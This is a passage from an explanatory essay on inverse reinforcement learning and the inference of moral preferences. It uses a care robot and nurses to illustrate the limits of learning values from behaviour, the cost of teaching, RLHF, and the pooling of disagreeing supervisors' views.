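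The learner also has to know what the shopper believes. Someone who thinks that *q* is 0.4 when it is really 0.05 will pay out of fear, and a learner that uses the true figure will infer a *g* of at least 25. Also, *g* measures how much the shopper's belief about the wrongness of stealing influenced the choice, not how wrong they think stealing is. A person can take the trinket while believing that theft is seriously wrong.

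### Why watching longer doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot work out both what people value and how they go wrong from recordings of their behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. (This *p* is unrelated to the penalty for an intrusion.) The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and lapses. The learner observes only the resulting policy, π = *p*(R).

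Every reward function is compatible with every policy π, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is. A less artificial example involves two shoppers at a till.

| | Reward for paying | Reward for stealing | Chooses the action with | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational shopper | 1 | −1 | the highest reward | pays |
| Anti-rational shopper | −1 | 1 | the lowest reward | pays |

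The anti-rational shopper has the opposite reward function and the opposite way of choosing, so he behaves exactly like the rational shopper in every shop. Watching them in more shops therefore can't tell them apart, although observing a person in several environments can reduce the ambiguity among rewards when the behavioural model is right. Yet a robot that acted on the shoppers' rewards would have to pay on behalf of the rational one and steal on behalf of the anti-rational one.

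Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Turning the rational shopper into the anti-rational one takes only two minus signs, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

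Some absurd explanations are probably shorter than the true one. In one, the person has no preferences and just follows π. In another, the person greedily collects a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes. Both take little more than a description of π, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces π. A sensible explanation also has to specify the size of every bias. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann use arguments of this kind to support their conjecture that sensible explanations are longer.

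They compare their result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. They call these assumptions "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Somebody has to build them into the learner. Without them, it can't even choose a safe policy, because for any policy it follows, some reward function would make its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

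Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat her. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he probably has the winning cards. Her call fits either motive, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

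If Alice were a program, a researcher who knew what its variables stood for could read the code and see whether it calculates odds or studies Bob. Nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain, so in practice we would watch how Alice plays when she knows what Bob is holding. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that in doing so we already rely on many normative assumptions about how people behave.

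A designer can rule out the anti-rational shopper by assuming that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. That assumption doesn't help with more ordinary cases. It can't distinguish a weak-willed thief who thinks stealing is wrong from a thief who sees nothing wrong with it, because both are fairly good at getting what they want. People tell such thieves apart by their blushes, excuses and apologies. These are behaviour too, and they are evidence of a belief only to someone who already assumes that people tend to apologise for what they think is wrong.

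### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

The usual normative assumption in IRL is that people are optimal, are Boltzmann-rational or follow the maximum-causal-entropy model. None of these models describes people exactly. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how far real behaviour can depart from such a model before the learner infers a badly wrong reward. They measured the error on a scale from 0, where the true and inferred rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. At about 0.5, the two rankings are more or less unrelated.

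If a person is Boltzmann-rational, a learner still ranks all policies correctly when it assumes the wrong value of β, the number that measures how reliable the person is. More generally, a departure from the Boltzmann model is harmless exactly when the person still behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person with nearly the same goals. We have no reason to expect this of behaviour shaped by habit or weakness of will.

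Other mistakes can be serious even when they are tiny. In the queue example, the outcome lasts, so the total values of waiting and pushing differ by nine times the difference between the two rewards. If the reward for being served fairly is 0.001 higher than for having pushed, the totals differ by 0.009, and with β at 1 the person will wait 50.2% of the time. Someone with the opposite preference will wait 49.8% of the time, so a learner that is off by half a percentage point can get the preference backwards. People this indifferent are presumably rare, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, but they prove that the problem remains even if the learner considers only large reward functions. A reward function can be large because it gives a reward of 1 at every step whatever the person does, while the part that influences behaviour is still tiny.

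A small error in the discount factor, γ, can do the same damage. Suppose a nurse can go straight to the bedside or stop at a basin on the way. We can alter any reward function by adding 900 for going to the basin and subtracting 1,000 for the next step, from the basin to the bedside. If γ is 0.9, the changes cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. For a learner that assumes 0.9, the original and altered functions therefore explain the nurse's behaviour equally well. But if the nurse's γ is 0.89, the altered function adds 900 − 890 = 10 to the value of stopping, which may be enough to change the best choice. Larger numbers can produce the same effect for any difference in γ, however small. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary a good deal, so a learner is unlikely to have the exact figure.

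Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for the dynamics. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a grid with a slippery floor. When it steps right, it is equally likely to land straight to the right, above that square or below it. One reward function might give 1 for each landing. Another might give −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each of the other two, which also averages 1. If both give the mirror-image landings on the left the same values with the signs reversed, they produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, they lead the agent in opposite directions. A learner that is wrong about how slippery the floor is can't tell which reward function to rely on.

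These are worst-case results. A single pair of reward functions that the learner might confuse is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the learner would do well with most others. Skalse and Abate suggest that a designer who can exclude strange reward functions in advance may avoid some of the problems, as long as the true one isn't excluded. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how badly learners do in typical cases.

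### Models of human mistakes

The obvious remedy is a behavioural model that includes the mistakes people are known to make. Temptation is a well-studied example. Most people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up, some of them take the 100 dollars. An agent with a constant discount factor would never change its mind like this. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + *kt* when it is *t* days away, produces the reversal. If *k* is 0.2, the 110 dollars are worth more a month ahead (15.3 against 14.3), but the 100 dollars are worth more on the day they become available (100 against 91.7).

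*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes two ways a person prone to temptation may plan. A naive planner doesn't foresee the temptation, so they take a route to a large reward that passes a small one, and stop at the small one. A sophisticated planner foresees this and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. The sophisticated planner is especially useful to a moral learner. A shopper who takes the long way home to avoid the trinket shop gives good evidence that they don't want to steal, even if they have stolen before, but a learner without a model of temptation would conclude that they enjoy the longer walk.

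Modelling the wrong bias can be as bad as modelling none. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works through the night at the end and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take, a common error called the planning fallacy. A learner that attributes this behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

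Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested many biases in the same framework. They started with the equation that an optimal agent uses to calculate values and changed one part at a time. Changing the transition probabilities produced optimists, pessimists and people who overestimate their control over events. Changing the discounting produced short-sighted people, and changing the rewards produced people who fear losses more than they value gains. All of these people were simulated, because the researchers could not check a learner's answer against a real person's reward function without knowing that function, and they could find it only by making assumptions about the person's biases. The same problem applies equally to moral beliefs.

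When the learner assumed that these biased people were Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted person went to a small reward nearby because they couldn't see a larger one further away, and the learner inferred that the distant reward was hardly better than the near one. The learner usually did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it misjudged the bias's strength. The extreme sensitivity in Skalse and Abate's theorems may therefore overstate the difficulty in ordinary cases, but the standard assumption of Boltzmann rationality did badly in these cases too.

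A bias can make a person's rewards *easier* to infer if the learner knows about it. On random problems with 64 possible reward functions, for every type of bias except loss aversion, the learner did better at some strength of the bias than with a perfectly rational person. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever their reward function was. A driver who planned only three steps ahead did the same, except that they went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed. With four possible reward functions, the learner gave the true one an average probability of about 50% after watching the driver who planned three steps ahead, and 25%, no better than a guess, after watching the one who planned seven.

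Weakness of will might be informative in the same way. If a nurse skips the knock only at the end of a double shift, and the learner knows how tiredness affects people, the point at which the nurse gives in would help it estimate how much knocking matters to them. But the learner also has to decide which of the nurse's choices is the lapse. If the nurse resolves on Sunday to knock at every door, then walks in without knocking on Wednesday, a model of temptation treats Sunday's resolution as the nurse's real view. It could also be that the nurse was being pious on Sunday and discovered their real view on Wednesday. Choosing between these readings requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which the learner cannot get from recordings of the nurse's behaviour.

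### Learning the mistakes from data

Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn how a person plans by training a neural network to imitate that planning. The network receives a map of the environment and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. Once the network is trained, the learner can use it to search for the reward function that best explains what the person did.

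Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a learner cannot infer both a person's reward function and how they plan from behaviour without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also tried two ways of excluding the anti-rational explanation, in which the person acts to minimise their reward. In one, the learner already knew the person's reward function in some tasks and used those tasks to learn how they plan. In the other, it assumed that the person was close to optimal and adjusted its model of their planning from there.

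Learning a planner from data could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the learned planner was a neural network that only approximated planning, and its errors outweighed this benefit. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better overall, even when the learner knew some of the rewards in advance. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, designers would need to combine learning from data with what psychologists know about biases. Neural planners that make fewer errors could change this.

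The need for known rewards is also a problem when learning moral rules. Researchers can set the rewards in a navigation task, but to study how a nurse's conduct departs from their beliefs, the learner would need cases in which it already knew what the nurse believed. The practical way to find out is to ask, which adds what the nurse says to the evidence of what they do. People can be mistaken or dishonest about their own beliefs, but a nurse who says "I should have knocked" gives the robot evidence of their beliefs that it couldn't have got from the corridor camera.

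### People who are still learning

The methods so far assume that a person's way of acting stays the same while the learner watches, but a nurse in their first week is still finding out how residents react. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, showed that a beginner's choices can reveal more about their preferences than an experienced person's. In their simplest example, one action usually leads to an apple and another to a banana. If instead both actions are equally likely to give either fruit, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets an apple probably likes apples if they repeat the action, and probably doesn't if they switch.

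In a simulated grid with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan tested how well an algorithm infers a person's reward function when it uses a wrong assumption about whether the person is still learning. After 181 recorded attempts, it assigned the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%. The errors were worst in the early attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. An algorithm that correctly modelled the person as learning, but used a wrong model of how they learn, usually did much better. With one type of beginner, it assigned the true reward function a probability of at least 20% across most of the range of wrong settings.

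In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) looked for guarantees about inferring someone's preferences while that person is still discovering them. Their example is a system that recommends films. Suppose first that the system knows only that the person improves, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The system can then do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice, but it can't learn how much they like the alternatives. If someone watches only thrillers, the system can't tell whether they hate everything else or like all films equally, however long it observes them.

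The system can do better if the person chooses in the Boltzmann way and their estimates of the rewards approach the true ones. It can then estimate the rewards from how often the person chooses each option, as in the queue example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error of such estimates shrinks towards zero if the person learns fast enough and keeps trying every option. It is still a conjecture that the system can also predict the person's eventual choice probabilities this accurately.

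These results all concern people who receive the true reward after each choice. You learn whether you enjoy a thriller by watching it, but a nurse who walks in on a resident won't reliably learn that it was wrong, since many residents won't complain. Suppose a new nurse knocks at every door in the first week, as their trainer taught them, but has stopped by the third month because skipping it saves time and nobody objects. A robot that assumes people improve with practice will treat the nurse's behaviour in the third month as the better evidence and infer that knocking doesn't matter.

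## How long would it take to teach complex cases?

Suppose the care robot has an ideal supervisor (a nurse who always acts on their moral beliefs) and a correct behavioural model of that nurse. The robot may still need more teaching than anyone has time for. The burden of teaching has four separate parts: the number of demonstrations the robot needs, the hours the nurse spends giving them, the computing time needed to infer a reward function, and the wait for rare cases to arise.

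The objection seems very strong if every kind of situation needs its own lesson. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features matter on the ward, such as whether the resident is asleep, an alarm is sounding or a visitor is in the room. These features make 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, kinds of situation. At one minute each, the nurse would need about 17,500 hours to show the robot every kind once, or roughly ten years of full-time work.

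### How moral considerations combine

The robot needs far fewer lessons if the features combine in a simple way. If each feature just adds to the reward or subtracts from it, the robot has only 20 weights to learn. But the rule about knocking has an exception for emergencies, which needs an extra weight for a pair of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs, which makes 210 weights in all. Some exceptions have their own exceptions, such as when the resident in danger has refused treatment, and these need weights for groups of three features.

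In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features. They showed that with *n* demonstrations, the squared error in the weights is proportional to *d*/*n*. Learning 210 weights therefore takes 10.5 times as many demonstrations as learning 20 to the same accuracy, and halving the error takes four times as many. They also proved that no method can do much better if the person fits the behavioural model and the outcome of each action is certain.

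The table below assumes 100 one-minute demonstrations per weight. In the last row, the nurse shows each kind of situation only once.

| What the robot has to learn | Unknown numbers | Demonstrations | Nurse's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 20 | 2,000 | 33 hours |
| Features and pairs | 210 | 21,000 | 350 hours |
| Features, pairs and threes | 1,350 | 135,000 | 2,250 hours |
| A separate verdict for every kind of situation | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 17,476 hours |

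Which row is realistic depends partly on a dispute in moral philosophy. Moral particularists hold that any consideration can count for an act in one situation and against it in another, and that no general rule determines which. If they are right, the robot may face something like the last row. But the rules nurses follow at work tend to have a few exceptions each, which fits the middle rows better.

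The small numbers also depend on somebody having listed the right features. Without features, the learner has to treat every kind of situation as a separate state, and the known guarantees become much worse. Komanduru and Honorio showed that on the order of *n*² log(*nk*) samples are enough for *n* states and *k* actions. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that the learner needs at least on the order of *n* log *n*. With a million states and four actions, and ignoring constant factors, the lower bound is more than 10 million samples and the number known to be enough is more than 10 trillion. Part of this effort goes into estimating the dynamics of the environment, which has nothing to do with morals.

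The number of samples needed grows similarly for a learner that keeps every reward function that fits the behaviour, instead of choosing one. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) proves that this number grows at least with the square of the number of states and the cube of the number of steps in the task.

### Waiting for rare cases

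Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result is limited for moral rules because their measure of error counts a mistake in a weight only to the extent that it affects the behaviour in the demonstrations. If a feature rarely comes up, its weight can be badly wrong while the total error stays small. A fire at night might be such a feature, and the robot's weight for it could matter more than all the others.

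If a case arises once in 10,000 demonstrations, the chance of not seeing it in *N* demonstrations is 0.9999ᴺ, which falls to 5% when *N* is about 30,000. A robot that watches the nurse enter 100 rooms a day would need 300 days to see that many demonstrations. A case ten times as rare would take ten times as long. Even then, a single sighting may only put a loose limit on a weight, as the alarm did for the knocking penalty.

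A ward has many kinds of rare case. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a bound on the chance that the recordings miss at least one of the states an expert visits:

|S| × (1 − *p*)ᴺ

where |S| is the number of these states and *p* is the probability that a demonstration includes the rarest of them. With 100 kinds of case that each arise once in 10,000 demonstrations, the robot needs about 76,000 demonstrations to bring this bound down to 5%. So having 100 times as many rare cases only multiplies the wait by about 2.5, and most of the delay comes from how rare each case is.

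There is no need to wait for a case to occur if someone can stage it. For example, nursing homes already hold fire drills, and a nurse can show the robot what to do during one. The teaching time therefore also depends on who chooses the cases.

### Demonstrating only after a surprise

A supervisor could let the robot try each task and step in only when it gets something wrong. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) analyses this arrangement. It splits the supervisor's reward in each task into R and θ. R is the goal of the task, which the robot knows. θ is what the supervisor cares about in every task, such as health, finances and not violating moral or legal principles. In parallel parking, R rewards getting into the space, and θ includes not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

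For each new task, the robot proposes a policy. If the policy is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the best policy. Otherwise the person does nothing. Tasks can differ in their dynamics and goals, but θ must stay the same across tasks.

When the tasks arrive from outside, Amin and colleagues' algorithm keeps track of the values of θ that are still possible, in the form of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension per weight. It proceeds as follows:

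1. The robot acts as if θ were at the centre of the ellipsoid.
2. If the person is surprised, their demonstration must be better than the robot's policy under the true θ. This rules out one half of the ellipsoid.
3. The robot draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the other half, and continues from its centre.

Each surprise shrinks the volume by at least a fixed proportion, and the volume can't fall below a certain size without excluding the true θ. If every weight is between −1 and 1, the number of surprises is therefore at most

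2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d* / ε)

however awkward the sequence of tasks. With ε at 0.1 on the paper's normalised scale, the limit is about 4,400 surprises for 20 weights and about 564,000 for 210. These are worst cases for one algorithm. But Amin and colleagues also proved that, for any algorithm, an unlucky sequence of tasks can cause a number of surprises proportional to *d* log(1/ε), so some growth with the number of weights is unavoidable.

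The robot needs far fewer demonstrations when it chooses the tasks, on the order of log(1/ε) however many states there are. It sets up an artificial world in which the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0, and it adds a known bonus for staying. If the person stays, the state's own reward plus the bonus must be at least 0. The robot raises or lowers the bonus after each demonstration to halve the range of possible rewards, so after ten demonstrations it knows each state's reward to within 0.001.

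This result is less useful than it sounds, because one "demonstration" here includes a decision in every state. With a million states, the nurse would have to make about ten million decisions to give ten demonstrations. The robot must also be free to change the environment in any way. For example, to find the penalty for an intrusion, it would have to offer the nurse a series of bonuses of different sizes for walking in on people.

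The limit on surprises doesn't restrict when they happen, so in a nursing home the 4,000th could come after ten quiet years. If the robot can't choose the tasks, it may also never identify θ, and the nurse has to keep reviewing its work. Amin and colleagues argue that a poor policy shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't notice the problem. That seems reasonable for coffee, but an intrusion is a mistake even if the nurse misses it.

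They also considered a more realistic version in which the robot acts and the person corrects individual actions. The person takes over in the situation where the robot went wrong, because a demonstration from the start might never reach it. A single correction is noisy evidence, so the robot combines a batch before updating its beliefs. The limit on mistakes now grows roughly with 1/ε², so making the tolerance ten times as strict raises the limit about 100 times. If each mistake is a real intrusion, this is a bad way to teach privacy. The nurse would do better to review the robot's plans before it carries them out.

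### Letting the learner ask

Most learners can't redesign the world, but they may be able to choose which existing situations to ask about. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) let the learner choose because human time is scarce and risky situations may be rare in ordinary recordings. The learner picks a starting situation, and the person demonstrates from there, for instance by driving in a simulator for a while.

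Teaching time depends a good deal on which questions the learner asks. An earlier method asked about situations in which it couldn't predict the person's action. In one simulated world, it never stopped asking about a "jail" that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the person's choices are random and teach the learner nothing. Bajgar and colleagues' learner instead asks about the situations that are expected to reveal most about its own possible mistakes. In the same world, it learned the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials.

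They also proved an upper limit on the expected number of questions when the person is Boltzmann-rational. For 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a β of 4, and a robot allowed a 10% chance of losing more than 0.1, their formula gives about 1.5 trillion questions. In simulated grids with 100 squares, a version of the method that concentrates on the squares the robot will visit found the best policy after about 50. Limits of this kind can therefore be far higher than the number of questions needed in ordinary cases. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) found that a learner may need even fewer demonstrations if it chooses the environments in which it asks for them.

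### Choosing the best examples

A supervisor who already knows the rule can often choose better examples than a learner that has to search for it. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) describes a program that selects demonstrations for an IRL learner. Each demonstrated action rules out the reward weights under which some other action would have been better. The program draws many random sets of weights, counts how many are still possible after each candidate demonstration, and picks the demonstration that leaves the fewest.

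In one task, a robot crosses a map where dark ground drains ten times as much battery as light ground. The program starts its demonstration where the short dark route and the long light route are almost equally good, much as a nurse would choose cases close to the line between knocking and going straight in. Cakmak and Lopes compared these demonstrations with ones that started in random places. The learner needed about 16 times as many random demonstrations to do as well on the first map, and about eight times as many on the second.

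They then asked 80 people online to do the teaching. Each person chose a starting point, and the program drew the best route from there, so nobody could make a mistake in the route itself. Of the 40 people who received no advice, only five chose the best possible demonstrations. The other 40 received a short explanation that a path is informative if it shows what to do when the alternatives are also good, and 17 of them chose the best demonstrations. In the battery task, the demonstrations failed to rule out 54% of the possible weights without the advice and 30% with it, compared with 0.06% for the program's choice. The advice made a statistically significant difference in only one of the four tasks. It is easy to give, but even with it, people's teaching was on average far from the best possible.

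In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) found that the 2012 program often stops too early. If it shows two equally good actions in the same state, the learner can infer that their values are exactly equal. The remaining possible weights then lie on a flat slice through the space of weights. Because a slice has no volume, the program calculates that no uncertainty is left, even though the slice may contain very different weights.

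Brown and Niekum wrote a program that uses inequalities instead of volumes. It lists the inequalities that the weights must satisfy for the teacher's policy to be the best one, and deletes those that follow from the others. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that establishes the most inequalities still missing from the lesson. They tested both the new program and the old one on 20 random grids with 81 squares and eight features. The new program took about a second and chose about 17 single actions on average, after which the learner acted wrongly in 0.7% of squares. The most thorough version of the old program took nearly three hours and chose about eight actions, after which the learner acted wrongly in 19% of squares.

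Seventeen well-chosen actions were enough to teach a policy covering 81 squares. This is encouraging for moral teaching, but the program had the exact reward function, the dynamics and the features. A nurse may know what to do in each case without being able to list the inequalities behind those judgements.

The best lesson also depends on what the learner can do. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, simulated learners with their own constraints. In their grids, a star was worth 1 and a plus sign 0.9, and one learner strongly preferred to avoid the areas around the stars. When the teacher ignored this preference and kept showing it how to collect stars, the learner earned an average reward of 0.01. When the teacher took the preference into account, it earned 7.20. Similarly, if a care robot's safety limits keep it a metre from every bed, a nurse who demonstrates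 by leaning over the resident may teach it very little. Tschiatschek and colleagues also tested teachers who didn't know the learner's constraints but watched its attempts and adjusted their lessons. Over repeated rounds, these teachers came close to matching one with full knowledge.

### Treating demonstrated actions as obligations

Another way to save time is to draw stronger conclusions from each demonstration. Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, built a learner that does this in a simulated supermarket without inferring a reward function. If all the demonstrators take the same action in a state, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats each as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden.

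The learner's first task was to fetch a shopping basket in a supermarket with 437 possible positions, 88 of which were inaccessible or next to the basket. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner inferred an obligatory action in 278 of the other 349, which left it a choice in at most 71. It completed the task almost every time from the start of its training. An ordinary reinforcement learner took about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. When Scheutz and Little trained an ordinary learner on a full shopping trip, it sometimes broke more than 50 norms in a single early attempt.

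These savings leave out the work of producing the demonstrations. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learner that had practised for 2,500 rounds with a penalty of 50 for each norm violation. To apply the penalty, the researchers had written programs that detect 12 kinds of violation, including shoplifting and bumping into other shoppers. At one minute each, the 1,000 demonstrations would have taken people about 17 hours to give.

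Scheutz and Little acknowledge that many of the "obligations" are also just parts of an efficient route, and that a forbidden action may only be one that nobody needed. The learner treats unused actions as forbidden, the same inference that led the pedagogic robot to ban walking on the grass. This makes the learner cautious, which is useful while it is practising. But if an action has an unexpected result and puts the learner in a position that no demonstrator visited, it has no permitted action at all. The obligations also refer to exact positions, so they are of little use in a shop with a different layout.

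A second program looks for more general rules. It compared two complete shopping trips with different lists and noted what changed at the places both shoppers had visited. From this it inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These rules could apply in any supermarket, and the program needed only two demonstrations to find them. But it cannot distinguish moral requirements, such as paying, from conveniences, such as taking a basket.

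Scheutz and Little also ran maximum entropy IRL on the basket task. It recovered roughly the right reward function but took about 50 hours, so they concluded that IRL is infeasible for anything much more complex. The slowness was probably due more to their program than to the method, since Ziebart and colleagues had applied the same method to a vastly larger road network. Computing time is still an obstacle if the learner plans over an explicit list of states. With 1,048,576 states, a full table of transition probabilities for a single action has about 1.1 trillion entries. A planner can avoid most of that work by exploiting the structure of the problem, as Guo and colleagues' planner did.

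### Starting from a language model

All of these learners start without any concept of privacy, consent or danger, whereas a pretrained language model has already learned from text how people use these words. It can classify a resident calling for help and a resident who has fallen as both being in trouble, without being taught this on the ward. The supervisor therefore does not have to list features and can concentrate on teaching the model how to weigh considerations it already recognises.

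A common way to do this is to learn from comparisons. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If "knock first" scores two points more than "walk in", the formula predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The formula is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options, so the method shares that model's problems.

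Comparisons remove much of the wait for rare cases to occur, because a designer can describe a fire at three in the morning and ask the nurse what the robot should do. Somebody still has to think of the case. The nurse's answer may also be closer to their moral beliefs than what they do at the end of a double shift.

The number of comparisons still depends on how complicated the rule is, because each comparison gives at most one yes-or-no answer. If the learner places each weight on a scale with 16 steps, each weight takes four answers, so 20 weights need at least 80 comparisons and 210 weights need at least 840. At one minute each, 840 comparisons take 14 hours. Learning a separate yes-or-no verdict for every kind of situation would still take more than a million answers. These minimums assume perfectly chosen questions and a person who makes no mistakes.

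Written principles can reduce the human work further. In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method in which people write a list of principles and a language model does most of the judging. The model answers a request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of new answers according to the principles, and developers use these comparisons to train the reward model. In the original version, AI feedback replaced human comparisons about harmlessness, but people still compared answers for helpfulness.

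With this method, a supervisor can state a rule and its exception in one sentence, such as "knock before entering unless someone may be in danger". The sentence covers all 1,048,576 kinds of situation. How it applies to each depends on the model's interpretation of "danger", which the supervisor has not taught.

Researchers have also applied IRL itself to language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes learning from example answers as an IRL problem. A reward model learns to distinguish people's answers from the language model's, while the language model learns to produce answers more like theirs. As with robots, a model that has inferred a reward can depart from the examples and still serve the person's goal.

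*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) infers an explicit reward from demonstrations alone, using a small set of features of each response. The reward improved models' answers whether or not the models had already trained on demonstrations. It could also teach one model to adapt to the preferences of different audiences. A reward with few features should need few demonstrations, but someone again has to choose the features.

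For a learner that starts from a language model, the number of lessons no longer seems to be the main obstacle, at least for rules with a moderate number of exceptions. But the supervisor still has to find out whether the model has understood the rules. If a nurse checks *N* randomly chosen cases and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that the model errs in fewer than about 3 in *N* cases. To show that it errs less than once in 10,000 cases, they have to check about 30,000 without finding a mistake, as many as the robot had to watch to see a one-in-10,000 event. At one minute per case, this takes 500 hours. A second AI system could check much faster, but if it misunderstands "danger" in the same way as the first, it will approve the same mistakes.

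## Whose moral views does the machine learn?

Even if a nurse teaches the care robot everything they believe about privacy, consent and danger, another nurse may disagree. IRL fits one reward function to the recorded behaviour, so a robot that learns from one nurse acquires that nurse's moral views, including any that colleagues and residents would reject.

Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that most IRL approaches assume a single expert. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, say this assumption is hard to meet in practice. A single reward function can represent one person's conflicting norms by weighting each norm, but it can't represent two people who disagree about the weights. An obvious remedy is to record the whole staff and train the learner on all the recordings at once.

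### What pooling does to a disagreement

Suppose a resident has received a bad diagnosis. On this ward, 70% of the nurses always tell the family, and 30% never do, because they think the news is the resident's to share. The learner gets one recording from each nurse, without names. A maximum-entropy learner looks for rewards that satisfy

exp(R(tell)) / [exp(R(tell)) + exp(R(say nothing))] = 0.7

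which gives

R(tell) − R(say nothing) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

This reward function describes one person who mildly prefers telling families and doesn't tell them three times in ten, but nobody on the ward behaves that way. More recordings don't help, because data from a thousand nurses would only make the estimated reward difference of 0.85 more precise. The reward models used to train language models have the same problem. If 70% of raters prefer one answer to another, that answer scores 0.85 points higher.

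If the robot maximises the inferred reward, it will tell every family. It would do the same if only 51% of the nurses told families, even though the difference in reward would then be 0.04. The robot is following majority rule, although nobody chose that rule. It also counts recordings instead of people. Suppose that of ten nurses, the seven who tell families appear in one recording each and the three who don't appear in three each. The count is then seven to nine, so the robot tells no families. If the robot instead copies the nurses' overall probabilities, it tells seven families in ten at random, which every nurse would think wrong in some cases.

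The pooled reward also predicts badly when another consideration affects the choice. To keep the numbers finite, suppose the nurses who "always" tell do so 99 times in 100, and those who "never" tell do so once in 100. Their rewards for telling are about +4.6 and −4.6. Now suppose that phoning the family would delay other work, which lowers every nurse's reward for telling by 2.

| Probability of telling the family | No other work | Other work waiting |
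|---|---|---|
| Nurses who favour telling | 99% | 93% |
| Nurses who oppose telling | 1% | 0.1% |
| Actual average for the ward | 70% | 65% |
| Prediction from the pooled reward | 70% | 24% |

The delay barely affects the nurses' decisions, because most of them feel strongly one way or the other. The learner fits a single weak preference to these two strong, opposing views, so it wrongly predicts that the delay will change most decisions. A robot that maximises the pooled reward would stop telling families whenever it was busy, though neither group of nurses would accept being busy as a reason.

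### Sorting supervisors into groups

The learner can detect the disagreement if it knows which person made each decision. Someone with a mild preference of 0.85 would make the same choice ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. If every nurse on the ward repeats their own choice ten times in a row, the nurses must have different reward functions.

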